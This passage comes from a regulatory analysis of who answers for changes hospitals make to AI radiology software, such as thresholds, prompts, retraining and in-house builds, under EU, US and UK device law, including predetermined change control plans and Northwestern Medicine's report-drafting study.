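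To make up for the missing design records, he suggests that the new manufacturer's file could refer to a master file that the original company shows only to the notified body. This would protect the original company's trade secrets, but the notified body would have to accept the arrangement and the original company would have to cooperate.

IMDRF's draft uses different terms. Customisation means adjusting parameters within a range of previously validated options to suit a site. Localisation means retraining the model on local data, which calls for training and labelling materials specific to each deployment. Moving an operating point is customisation, while Cobbaert's sepsis example is localisation.

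IMDRF classifies changes by whether anyone retrains the model, while Cobbaert classifies them mainly by whether the user stays within the manufacturer's limits. Cobbaert's test is the better guide to responsibility, because a hospital can retrain a model with the manufacturer's permission or move a threshold without it. IMDRF's draft is more practical about running a customised device, calling for version control at every site, a way to return to an earlier state, and monitoring that checks whether the device stays within its set boundaries. The draft is meant for manufacturers and does not interpret any country's law, so it does not address a hospital that changes a device without the manufacturer's permission.

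Neither scheme clearly covers prompts. Rewriting a prompt does not retrain the model, and a free-text field has no set range of validated options.

### Six changes to one product

Each of the three invented hospitals can now make some changes to the chest X-ray tool. The table shows who would have to act if the same change took place in the EU or the United States.

| Change | European Union | United States |
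|---|---|---|
| Reorder report sections | Hospital records the change | Hospital records the change |
| Switch off a finding | Hospital corrects its template; manufacturer deals with the risk of misleading combinations | Same |
| Move the threshold within the offered range | Manufacturer must have evidence for the whole range | Manufacturer; new 510(k) if the range exceeds the cleared specification |
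| Rewrite the drafting prompt | Unsettled; hospital may take on manufacturer's duties | Unsettled; hospital may be a remanufacturer |
| Retrain on local reports | Whoever controls the retraining | Whoever controls the retraining |
| Add a new patient group | Manufacturer, if it extends the intended purpose; hospital's position unclear | Manufacturer, if it extends the indications; hospital's use is probably off-label |

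Hospital C moves the impression to the top of the report using the template editor that came with the product, which is ordinary use. Even a manufacturer making this change for every customer would probably only need to document it. FDA takes that view of a software change that lets a capsule camera system show four images at once instead of two, because the change does not significantly affect clinical function. The answer could differ if the new order pushed an urgent finding off the first screen, or if another system read the report by position and picked up the wrong section.

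Switching off rib fractures at Hospital B can make its reports misleading, because the template still prints "Bones: no abnormality". FDA finds no new risk in a seemingly similar example, where a manufacturer removes one of two measurements from a brain-activity monitor after a survey shows that customers do not use it in their decisions. Hospital B has to correct the template. The manufacturer must also act, because it offered both settings and should have foreseen that customers would combine them. If the pairing could cause serious harm and the manufacturer adds a new safeguard to prevent it, FDA's second question suggests that the safeguard itself may need a 510(k).

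Turning on a finding can be more serious. FDA would expect a new 510(k) from a manufacturer that adds a measurement to the same monitor, because an error in the new calculation could lead to a misdiagnosis. A hospital that activates a finding the manufacturer has hidden and never validated would be modifying the device rather than configuring it.

A manufacturer can offer a wider range of thresholds than it has validated. Suppose the software lets administrators choose any threshold from 0.30 to 0.70, but the manufacturer tested only 0.50. Hospitals A and B have chosen the lowest and highest values. Both have followed the instructions, so the manufacturer should answer for the untested settings. It must either produce evidence for the rest of the range or narrow the range it offers.

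Some of that evidence may be easy to produce. If the manufacturer kept the model's score for every test image, it can calculate sensitivity and specificity at any threshold without a new study. But only a test with radiologists using the chosen threshold would show how they respond to the flags. At 0.30, Hospital A gets twice as many false alarms as it would at 0.50, and its radiologists may begin to dismiss the flags.

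A product's public 510(k) summary can show how thoroughly its manufacturer tested the settings a user can select. The useful details are sensitivity and specificity at each setting, and any reader study and the setting it used. If the summary gives results only for the default setting, the public record does not support the others.

FDA gives two threshold examples involving a surgical robot that stops if its position sensors disagree. In the first, the manufacturer widens the permitted movement of the instrument's tip beyond the cleared specification, and needs a new 510(k) even though its own analysis found the wider limit safe. In the second, the manufacturer adjusts the sensor thresholds to prevent needless stops while the tip stays within the specification, and FDA requires no submission at that step. By the same reasoning, lowering a threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 is a minor change if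 the cleared specification includes 0.30. If it does not, the change more closely resembles FDA's example of an altered heart-rhythm detector, which needs a new 510(k) because its sensitivity and specificity have changed.

The law is least settled on prompts. Suppose Hospital A adds "be concise" to the drafting instructions, and its drafts lose their expressions of doubt. The hospital typed into a box that the manufacturer provided, which suggests that it was using the device rather than modifying it. But nobody tested the new instruction, and it has changed what the emergency doctor reads in the report. In the EU, the change may affect compliance and so fall under Article 16(1). In the United States, Bittleman's broad view would make it remanufacturing, but it is hard to show that a device no longer meets its specification if the manufacturer never specified how the drafts should express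 doubt.

An instruction such as "recommend follow-up for every nodule" is easier to judge because it gives the software a new clinical task. If the manufacturer's stated purpose does not include follow-up advice, the hospital has probably changed that purpose. Manufacturers could avoid much of the problem by locking the clinical part of the prompt and letting sites choose among tested styles. For products built on language models, IMDRF suggests recording prompts and responses, with privacy safeguards, and sending risky prompts for review.

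Hospital C next wants to retrain the model on its own reports from chest surgery patients. If the manufacturer does this, it must assess the result as a changed product. In the United States, the manufacturer would probably need a new 510(k) unless FDA had authorised the change in advance. If the hospital retrains the model without permission, it is in Cobbaert's fourth scenario. An EU hospital would take on the manufacturer's duties, subject to the in-house exemption, and an American one would struggle to argue that it had not remanufactured the device. Hospital C is in England, where the 2002 Regulations predate Article 16. Its position would depend on whether it meets an older definition of a manufacturer, which centres on placing a device on the market under one's own name.

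In the last change, Hospital A leaves the settings as they are but opens a children's emergency unit and sends the unit's X-rays to the same software, which the manufacturer tested only on adults. If the manufacturer wants to add children to the software's indications, it can work through FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the companion guidance that covers changes of use, and should expect to supply new evidence. In the EU, it would have to extend the intended purpose and the supporting clinical evaluation.

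The hospital's position is less clear. Remanufacturing requires an act done to the device, and sending it different images does not change it. US law also lets clinicians use a lawfully marketed device outside its label for their own patients. An EU hospital could make a similar argument about a single child. That argument is harder to make when a written protocol sends every child's X-ray to the software, because the hospital has then arguably given the device a new intended purpose, and Article 16(1) makes whoever does that answerable as its manufacturer. Even this is uncertain if the instructions never mention age, since the hospital can say that the stated purpose already included children.

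## Can local adaptation be approved in advance?

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask FDA to authorise future changes together with the device, including changes that will differ between hospitals. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists the changes and the tests each one must pass. A plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes, and FDA has published little on how site-by-site changes should work. The EU's AI Act has a comparable provision, but EU device law does not yet have one.

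In December 2022, Congress provided that a change consistent with a cleared predetermined change control plan needs no new 510(k). FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan should contain. FDA reissued it under the same title in August 2025, and that version is current. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the reissue and agrees with the 2024 text on the parts of a plan, the treatment of local changes and the six example devices. A short legal summary could miss small edits, so a manufacturer should still draft its plan from the August text.

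### What a plan contains

A plan begins with a description of modifications. FDA advises manufacturers to list only a few, each specific enough to test. For each change, the manufacturer states how often it expects to make it, whether a person or the software will make it, and whether every copy of the device will receive it. Suitable changes include retraining to improve performance, support for new scanners, and improvements for a particular group of patients within the original indications.

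Every change must keep the device within its intended use. In an FDA example similar to the invented chest X-ray tool, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and its plan allows retraining for higher sensitivity. The manufacturer uses the same images to train the software to detect pneumothorax. Although the new function is as accurate as the old one, it needs a new submission because the plan did not include it. Similarly, a manufacturer with a plan for improving detection of 20 findings could not use that plan to switch on a 21st at one hospital.

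The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make each change safely. It covers data collection and labelling, retraining, testing, and release. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original device and the version it replaces, which would expose a slow decline over several updates.

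Finally, the impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. The combined effects are harder to assess for local changes because each hospital may end up with a different combination.

If a change misses its pass mark, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. It may repeat the test only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Corrupted image files might qualify, but an unlucky sample would not. Releasing the change anyway departs from the plan, and FDA would generally regard the device as adulterated and misbranded, which are grounds for seizure or an injunction. The manufacturer can still seek authorisation for the failed change through a new submission.

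The manufacturer should state in the labelling that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may alter its performance. After each update, it should describe the change, the supporting data and the device's current performance. FDA expects the labelling to include site-specific modifications, so two hospitals with the same product might need different instructions. FDA also asks manufacturers whether users will be able to read the new labelling before an update, or decline the update.

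### When the change differs between hospitals

Like Cobbaert, FDA distinguishes global changes, which apply identically to every device, from local ones, which may reflect the characteristics of a hospital or patient. The manufacturer should state in the plan which local factors justify a different version. At a January 2025 webinar, FDA's MiRa Jacobs particularly encouraged manufacturers planning local changes to discuss them with the agency before submitting.

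The guidance's only site-specific example is hypothetical. The manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings plans to retrain it for patients with a condition that was too rare in the original data. It retrains the model on new data, checks the model's recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, and installs the update only at the sites where it applies. No new submission is necessary, and the revised labelling explains how the model accounts for "local experience and prevalence".

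This example confirms that FDA will consider different versions at different hospitals. However, FDA does not say how many patients each site should contribute or whether the software must pass separately at every site, and a manufacturer would need to know both. In an appendix, FDA asks manufacturers how they will determine the sample size but sets no minimum.

FDA expects manufacturers to follow the protocol strictly. In a second version of the ventilator example, the manufacturer makes the planned change but has to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the right answer), so it needs a new submission. By the same reasoning, if a protocol called for three specialist readers, a hospital with one specialist could not use that person's readings instead without a new submission.

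FDA's examples of suitable changes do not include changes to detection thresholds. The closest category is improving performance through retraining, but moving a threshold trades missed cases against false alarms without changing the model. The manufacturer would have to argue that the local setting at least maintains safety and effectiveness, which FDA accepts as an aim for a planned change.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is only for changes that would otherwise require a new submission, so a hospital does not need one to choose a threshold within a range FDA has already cleared. A plan is useful when the right setting depends on local data that do not exist when the manufacturer applies.

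### A threshold rule for each site

Suppose FDA clears the invented chest X-ray tool with a default pneumothorax threshold of 0.50 and a plan for adjusting it at each American hospital. The hospital proposes a new threshold, and the manufacturer runs the software at that threshold on 100 of the hospital's X-rays that show a pneumothorax and counts how many it flags. The hospital can use the new threshold if the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity is at least 90%. Otherwise, it keeps the default.

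A Wilson interval gives the range of true sensitivities that are reasonably compatible with a test result. If the software finds x of n cases, p is x/n and z is 1.96, the lower end is:

(p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Finding 96 of the 100 cases passes, with a lower end of 90.2%, but finding 95 fails, with a lower end of 88.8%. With only 100 cases, the true figure could plausibly be below 90% even when the result is 95%.

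Hospital A wants a threshold of 0.30, at which the tool's true sensitivity is 96%. On average the tool will find 96 of 100 cases, exactly the number it needs to pass, so the outcome depends largely on chance, with a 63% probability of passing. The rule is much better at rejecting poor settings, since a threshold with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass only about 2% of the time.

The plan would also need a minimum specificity. Otherwise a hospital could set the threshold to zero, flag every X-ray and pass with perfect sensitivity. FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent a gain in one measure from causing an unacceptable loss in another.

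The hardest part for a small hospital is finding enough cases. Suppose a hospital takes 5,000 chest X-rays a year and 1% of them, or 50, show a pneumothorax. The table gives the calculation for three possible sample sizes, although a manufacturer would have to choose one when writing the plan.

| Local pneumothorax cases | Fewest the software must find | Time to collect them | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 96% |
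|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35 | About 8 months | 24% |
| 100 | 96 | 2 years | 63% |
| 200 | 189 | 4 years | 89% |

No sample with fewer than 35 cases can pass, even if the software finds every one. Hospital A, where 5% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, would need 2,000 X-rays to collect 100 cases. The small hospital would need 10,000. It could use archived images, but FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep data relevant as equipment and patients change.

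Someone also has to establish which X-rays show a pneumothorax. At one minute per image, a reader would need about 167 hours to review 10,000. Searching signed reports for the word "pneumothorax" is quicker, but it misses the cases that the original radiologist overlooked. If the software tends to overlook the same cases, the test will overstate its sensitivity.

If the hospital uses its own images to choose the threshold, it needs a second set of cases for testing, because FDA wants test data kept separate from the data used for tuning. If the hospital instead tried several values on the same 100 cases and reported whichever passed, the result would be too optimistic. All of this work settles the threshold for only one of the tool's 20 findings.

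The fallback is also flawed because it can return a hospital to a less sensitive threshold when a more sensitive one narrowly fails. Suppose Hospital A finds 95 cases at 0.30, fails, and returns to the default of 0.50. Every X-ray that scores above 0.50 also scores above 0.30, so the default cannot find more than 95 of those cases and will probably find about 90. The default has fewer false alarms and FDA has reviewed it, so returning to it is legally safe. But a better plan would test both thresholds on the same images and require the manufacturer to investigate if the default also did badly.

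A passing test result can also become outdated as scanners and patients change. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after sale, points out that FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because this is not a reportable event. The manufacturer would therefore have to include later checks at each site in its plan. FDA recommends monitoring in real use and asks for criteria for when to return a device to an earlier version.

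### How many products have a plan

Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) lists 86 AI devices that FDA authorised between April and June 2026. Twelve of them, or 14%, referenced a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Seven of the 12 were radiology products and one was a pathology product. Judging by the consultancy's short descriptions, none of the 12 devices drafts diagnostic reports.

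The list shows which products have a plan, but not what the plans allow or whether any permits different changes at different hospitals. That information may be in a product's public 510(k) summary, where FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the planned modifications, test methods and performance requirements. For example, a hospital considering Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity could look up K260406 and check whether the summary mentions site-specific changes. If it does not, the hospital should ask the manufacturer.

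The manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the scarring lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has put such a plan into practice. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated device had to meet the same statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The protocol kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and allowed subgroup results to fall below the earlier version's by no more than an agreed margin. The paper covers a single updated device rather than separate versions for different hospitals.

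A manufacturer may have little reason to write a plan for a single change to all its devices, because it can sometimes use a special 510(k), a faster procedure for changes to its own product. Innolitics found a median wait of 29 days for special 510(k)s in the same quarter, compared with 170.5 days for traditional ones. The case for a plan is stronger when changes are local, since no manufacturer would want to file a separate submission for each of 200 hospitals.

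### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes an exception for changes that the provider defined during the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. The Act does not specify how detailed that record must be. The exception is written for systems that continue to learn after sale, and a threshold that a person sets once does not learn. But the Act's definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment, so setting the threshold should not require a new assessment if the provider planned for it.

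The exception does not settle whether a change can be approved in advance under device law, which applies alongside the AI Act. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds no direct equivalent of "substantial modification" in the Medical Device Regulation. A manufacturer manages changes mainly through its quality system and its notified body's oversight. It can have a range of thresholds assessed from the start, but describing a later change in advance does not give it a general right to make that change.

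Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* that the cost of repeated assessments often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose models do not change. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would add predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to device law. A manufacturer would submit a plan with its application and could later make the listed changes without a new authorisation. Solicitors Journal reports that the plans could also cover changes to the manufacturer's quality system.

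Baker McKenzie says that, under the proposal, notified bodies would sort changes into those that need no prior notification, those that need no prior approval and those that must wait for approval. They would also agree a change control plan with the manufacturer "where appropriate". The firm expects a delay before manufacturers benefit, because notified bodies would first have to revise their procedures and contracts. Parliament and the Council were still considering the proposal when Freyer and colleagues assessed it in August 2026.

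Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans but think they will help only with changes that a manufacturer can predict when it applies for approval. In their view, American experience shows that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. They want EU guidance on what evidence and monitoring a plan requires and when a change outside the plan should lead to reassessment. They do not discuss plans under which hospitals would receive different versions of a device.

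The UK's MHRA endorsed the general idea in 2023, when it published guiding principles for such plans with FDA and Health Canada. The principles call for clearly defined changes that the manufacturer can verify. They are not legislation, and Great Britain's device regulations predate such plans. An FDA-authorised plan therefore does not permit the manufacturer to make the same change at Hospital C in England.

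### Changes the hospital devises itself

A PCCP belongs to the manufacturer. FDA authorises it as part of a particular device, and the manufacturer must carry out every change under its own quality system. Hospital staff can supply X-rays, help with testing and install the update, but they cannot add their own changes to the plan. If a hospital moves a threshold outside the cleared range, a manufacturer's plan that covers other changes does not protect it.

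The manufacturer also decides whether to have a plan. A hospital can ask for one when it negotiates a contract, but a small customer has little influence over a product sold to hundreds of sites. If the manufacturer does propose a plan, FDA must agree to it, and if they cannot agree on its contents, FDA may authorise the device only after the manufacturer withdraws the plan. Changing an authorised plan generally requires another submission.

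Prompts are especially difficult to plan for. A manufacturer can test a new threshold by counting the pneumothoraces it misses, but to test an instruction such as "be concise", the manufacturer would have to decide which expressions of doubt must remain in the draft and then check many drafts for them. At the January 2025 webinar, FDA's Amir Khan said that the guidance applies to generative AI but makes no specific recommendations for it.

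A manufacturer might use another language model to check the system's draft reports. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) observes that FDA has set no validation thresholds for such automated judges and has not said what evidence a change chosen by one would need. The paper proposes that manufacturers arrange an independent clinical evaluation of any such change made under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). That is a sensible precaution, because a judge that favours short, confident text could approve drafts that hide a radiologist's doubt.

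Hospital A could ask the manufacturer to offer "be concise" as a tested option. The manufacturer could then include it in a new submission, or in a plan if FDA agreed that the tests were adequate.

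## What may a hospital build for itself?

A hospital in the European Union may build or modify a medical device for its own patients without a CE mark or review by a notified body if it meets the conditions in Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation. In Great Britain, the MHRA allows something similar. The United States has no written equivalent for AI software, but American health systems still build their own, and radiologists at one have used its model to draft thousands of reports.

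### The conditions in Article 5(5)

Article 5(5) exempts an in-house device from most of the regulation, but not from the safety and performance requirements in Annex I. The regulation on in vitro diagnostics has a matching article. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) is not legally binding, but it explains how national authorities read both articles.

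On this reading, a hospital manufactures a device if it assembles one from parts, combines products into something new, or modifies an existing device to create a new one. The starting product does not have to be a medical device. Software that a hospital develops for its own professionals to use on site can qualify, but an app that patients use at home cannot.

Article 16(1) leaves open what happens when a hospital, rather than an individual doctor, changes the intended purpose of a CE-marked product for its own use. Under the guidance, Article 5(5), the in-house rule, applies. Hospital B could then avoid a full conformity assessment for an altered chest X-ray tool, but only if it met every condition of that rule.

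The same safety and performance requirements apply to a hospital as to a company. The hospital must manage risks throughout the device's life, including the risk that staff will use it wrongly, and must have data showing that the device performs as intended. If the device falls short of a requirement, the hospital must publish a reasoned justification. Nobody outside the hospital checks this work beforehand. The national authority can ask for the hospital's documents later, so they are the main evidence that the hospital complied.

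A quality system must govern how the hospital makes and uses the device. The system may be limited to the departments involved, and the regulation's list of topics for commercial manufacturers serves as a guide. Pathology laboratories must also comply with EN ISO 15189, the quality standard for medical laboratories, or with national rules. The Coordination Group warns that EN ISO 15189 is not enough by itself because it does not cover device manufacture.

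The hospital must also show that no equivalent product on the market can meet the specific needs of a target patient group at the appropriate level of performance. Patients form such a group if they share a disease, condition or other characteristic. One example in the guidance is a hospital that treats children when the CE-marked devices are meant only for adults and children's results differ significantly from adults'. The hospital must search the market before it first makes the device and review its justification regularly. If a suitable CE-marked product appears later, the original decision remains valid, but the hospital should begin moving to that product.

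A hospital may not transfer a device it built for itself to another legal entity. Several hospitals can be one entity if a single organisation runs them with shared quality systems, and one building can house several entities. Staff may use software remotely within these limits. A hospital may also send another institution a written protocol for making the device, because a protocol is not a device.

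The exemption does not cover manufacture on an "industrial scale", a term the law does not define. The guidance also excludes devices that a hospital makes purely for financial reasons, and member states can restrict particular types of device.

### A language model fitted to local templates

Suppose Hospital B downloads a general language model and runs it on its own servers. The hospital's developers write prompts and train the model further on old reports. The tool uses a radiologist's written findings to draft an impression in the hospital's template, with a likely diagnosis and a follow-up recommendation. Suggesting a diagnosis makes the tool a medical device. If it only arranged the findings under headings, the hospital would not need the exemption.

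| Condition | Difficulty for Hospital B | Papers to keep |
|---|---|---|
| One legal entity | Easy while only its own staff use the tool | Record of where the software runs and who has access |
| No industrial scale | Easy with a single installation | Short note on the number of copies and why the hospital needs them |
| Quality system | Moderate, because procedures written for patient care may not cover software design | Procedures for development, suppliers, changes, incidents and corrections |
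| Safety and performance | Hard, because the hospital did not build the underlying model | Risk file, design description, test results, instructions for users |
| No equivalent product | Hardest | Market search, comparison with CE-marked products, dated reviews |

The hospital must also publish a declaration that gives its name and address, identifies the device and states that it meets the safety and performance requirements. The supporting file must describe the device's intended purpose, design, manufacture and performance. For a language model, a useful file would include the exact model version, the prompts, the source of the training reports and the tests that each release had to pass. Replacing the underlying model with a newer one would be a critical change, which the hospital should evaluate and document.

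Hospital B could rent a supplier's servers to run the model without transferring its device, but the file would be harder to maintain because the supplier might update the model without notice. The Coordination Group lists control of suppliers among the matters to document, so Hospital B would need a contract that fixes the model version or gives the hospital time to test a new one.

The need for local templates is a poor argument for the exemption, because Article 5(5) concerns the needs of a patient group, and a preferred order of headings is a need of the radiologists. If a CE-marked product drafts the same impressions and lets each site load its own template, the hospital will struggle to explain why it cannot buy that product. The case for building a system in-house weakens as commercial products become more configurable.

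Saving money or radiologists' time may not be enough either, because purely financial motives are excluded. Hospital B would have a stronger case if it showed that available products perform poorly for a specific group of patients. For example, it might find that they draft misleading impressions for people who have had part of a lung removed, and that its own model does not. To show this, the hospital would need access to the rival products so that it could test them and its own model on the same cases.

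### What the Commission would relax

The European Commission's December 2025 proposal would loosen the ban on transfers. A hospital could pass an in-house device to another health institution if it could justify the transfer on grounds of public health, patient safety or patient health, or to respond to a public health emergency. Both institutions would have to keep the device traceable, and the recipient would report incidents to the hospital that supplied it. Hospital B could share its drafting tool with a neighbouring hospital on one of these grounds, but not just to save it a licence fee.

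The proposal would also reduce the paperwork. The hospital would still need enough documentation for an authority to check that the device meets the safety and performance requirements, but the law would no longer separately require a description of the manufacturing facility and process. The hospital would also lose the duty to take all necessary measures to ensure that manufacture follows the documentation. Authorities would keep their right to inspect the hospital's activities.

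The test of equivalent products would remain for medical devices, including radiology software. However, a hospital that learned of a suitable commercial product could keep making and using its own device for up to 10 years. Ten years is a long time for language models, and the hospital could spend most of it using a tool that performs worse than the products on sale.

Pathology would gain more. The Commission would delete the equivalence condition for in vitro diagnostics altogether, according to the Association for Laboratory Medicine's comparison of the present and proposed texts. A hospital's pathology department could then build software to sort cervical smears even if a good commercial version existed, while the radiology department would still have to justify its chest X-ray tool.

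BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents healthcare professionals, wants the changes to Article 5(5) to reduce hospitals' administrative burden and support safe sharing without weakening safety standards or the transparency of clinical evidence. The current conditions apply until the proposal becomes law.

### Great Britain and the United States

The British exemption is based partly on custom. MHRA's *General information on the Health Institution Exemption* tells hospitals to treat the exemption as applying to all medical devices and accessories, provided they meet its conditions and follow leading practice guidelines. MHRA describes this as long-standing practice and still intends to put it into regulations. It also advises against the term "in-house", since a device does not qualify merely because a hospital made it. Hospital C could therefore build its own reporting system, but its legal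 basis for doing so would be less secure than Hospital B's.

US rules give hospitals less room to build their own devices. FDA's four conditions for decision-support software concern what the software does, not who wrote it, so a hospital's image-reading model is as much a device as a company's. US registration rules exempt licensed practitioners who make devices solely for use in their own practice, but they do not mention hospitals. Applying that exemption to a model that serves every radiologist in a large health system would require a very broad reading of it.

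In 2024, FDA issued a rule to bring laboratories' own tests, including those hospitals make for themselves, under device requirements. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025. The ruling concerned laboratory tests, so it does not settle whether a radiology department's software needs authorisation.

*Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that federal agencies review only a fraction of the medical AI that affects care. Every state introduced AI-related legislation in 2025, but that December President Trump signed an executive order meant to undo most state AI laws and discourage new ones. A hospital that builds its own model therefore relies on FDA's restraint, which the agency could end, and on state rules that may not last.

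Still, Digital Health Insights' *Amid tech's AI push, some health systems forge their own path* (2026) describes the largest health systems pursuing their own AI even as OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon launched healthcare products.

### Northwestern Medicine's drafting tool

The best-documented example comes from Northwestern Medicine, a health system with 12 hospitals in and around Chicago. Its staff built a model that drafts reports for X-rays of every part of the body. They had earlier built one for chest X-rays alone and tested it on 500 emergency department images. Emergency physicians rated the earlier model's reports about as accurate as those of the hospital's own radiologists (Huang, Neill and colleagues, 2023, *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department*).

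*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) then followed the whole-body model in live use from November 2023 to April 2024. The model is small by current standards, with about 86 million parameters for reading images and 125 million for writing text. The developers trained it on the health system's own data. For each examination, it receives the new X-ray, one earlier study, the reason for the examination and the name of the radiologist who will read it. The draft is usually ready within seconds. It appears in a template inside the department's ordinary reporting software, and the radiologist edits it before signing.

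The researchers compared 11,980 reports that radiologists wrote with the model's help against 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they began using it. They excluded reports that a trainee had helped to write. Average documentation time fell by 29.4 seconds, or 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Documentation time did not change over the same period in a comparison group of radiologists who did not use the model, so it is unlikely that the whole department had simply become faster.

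The total time saved is less clear. Huang and colleagues report a net saving of just over 63 hours, but 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 studies comes to about 98 hours. Radiologists also edited the drafts substantially, typically making 31 word changes per 100 words in chest reports and 63 in other reports.

Other radiologists reviewed 800 reports without knowing which ones the model had helped to draft. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or text quality. Corrections after signing were about equally rare, at 17 with the model and 16 without it. These results are reassuring but do not prove that the reports were equally good. The reviewers all agreed on clinical accuracy in only 61% of cases, and a mistake is corrected only if somebody notices it.

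The study also tested whether the drafts could be used to identify patients with an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. For this part, the software ran in shadow mode, processing real cases in real time without showing its alerts to clinicians. It screened 97,651 X-rays and raised 78 alerts, of which 56 were true pneumothoraces. It flagged 24 of the 33 cases that met the researchers' criteria for urgency, a sensitivity of 73%. With so few cases, the Wilson confidence interval is wide, from 56% to 85%. The study judged the software against the radiologists' final reports, so a pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the software overlooked would not count as a miss.

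The model's main advantage was speed. Its alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, whereas radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one case, an emergency department sent a patient home with a large pneumothorax and called the patient back six hours later. The model had flagged the X-ray, but nobody saw the alert because it was running in shadow mode. Six alerts fell outside the criteria because details of the patient's location and earlier reports reached the software late.

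The researchers did not assign radiologists to the model at random, and they studied a single health system whose own staff had built the software. They also acknowledge that comparing each radiologist with their own earlier work is weaker than having two people read the same X-ray. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a later study of a different model, used the stronger design, with two junior radiologists reporting on each patient, one with an AI draft and one without. Reports written with a draft averaged 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for the others. The gain is modest and may not apply to experienced radiologists like Northwestern's.

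If Article 5(5) applied to Northwestern's model, Northwestern's 12 hospitals might count as one legal entity. The developers also kept detailed records of drafts, edits and timings. But the model's clearest benefit was saving radiologists time, which does not by itself show that a group of patients had a need no commercial product could meet. The pneumothorax alerts would be better evidence of that need.

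### Gottlieb's proposal for academic centres

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* support the plan.

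The proposal follows Gottlieb's earlier criticism of FDA's approach to AI tools built into patient record systems, in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025). According to Craven's *Gottlieb* (2025), he thought FDA was classifying such tools as devices regardless of their intended use, possibly against the purpose of the 2016 law. FDA's January 2026 guidance eased some of that pressure for software that works on text, but not for models that read images.

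The practical case for separate rules is good. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) notes that FDA designed its frameworks for static devices with specific indications, while a hospital may want to revise its own model every few months. An academic centre also has the developers, the users and the patients' later records in one place, so it can find and correct errors faster than a distant manufacturer. The Association of American Medical Colleges told the government in February 2026 that uncertainty was making AI harder to adopt (Rosenstein, 2026, *AAMC Responds to HHS RFI on Accelerating Use of AI*).

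One objection is that patients would get unequal protection. Two people with the same chest X-ray could receive reports drafted under different safety rules because one went to a university hospital and the other to a community hospital that bought its software. Even some academic centres prefer a single system. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* asks for a unified approach to health AI, whether the developer is a records company, an AI company or a researcher. Article 5(5) limits the inequality by requiring European hospitals to look for an equivalent product before building their own, and Congress could copy that condition.

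Outside scrutiny is the harder problem. Mello (2025) told a congressional hearing that most healthcare organisations do little vetting of AI tools before using them. Academic centres probably have more expertise than most, but a centre that has spent years on a model has reasons to judge it favourably. Northwestern published its results, including the missed pneumothoraces, but regulators who relied on hospitals to volunteer such evidence would learn least about the worst tools.

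Laboratory regulation offers one way to provide that scrutiny. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, US laboratories must be certified and inspected. *Regulation of artificial intelligence in healthcare* proposes adapting this model to clinical AI, to complement more centralised oversight, because the quality requirements for laboratory testing and clinical AI overlap. Such a system could cover community hospitals as well as academic ones, and purchased software as well as a hospital's own. It would require inspectors who can judge a language model, and hospitals would have to pay for the inspections.

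## Why do local reporting requirements clash with standards?

Hospitals design reports for the people who read them, while standards bodies define data fields that any hospital's software should be able to read. Local requirements clash with standards when a hospital records less detail than a standard field holds, or gives a code or number a different meaning from the standard's. Software can then convert the report into the standard format and pass every technical test while changing the report's clinical meaning.

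### Standards for reports and standards for manufacturers

Some standards describe the report and its data. Others describe how a manufacturer should manage quality, write software and control risk. The two kinds support different claims, but sales brochures often list them together.

A report or interface shows conformance when it agrees with a published data or reporting standard. These are the main ones in radiology and pathology:

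| Standard | What it covers | What can still be wrong in a conforming report |
|---|---|---|
| DICOM Structured Reporting | Measurements and findings, with links to the images | The measurement |
| HL7 FHIR | Exchange of reports and coded findings between record systems | The finding, or the code chosen for it |
| IHE MRRT profile | A shared format for report templates | The choice of fields |
| RadLex, SNOMED CT, LOINC | Shared terms and codes | The match between code and patient |
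| BI-RADS | Wording and numbered categories for breast imaging | The category the radiologist chose |
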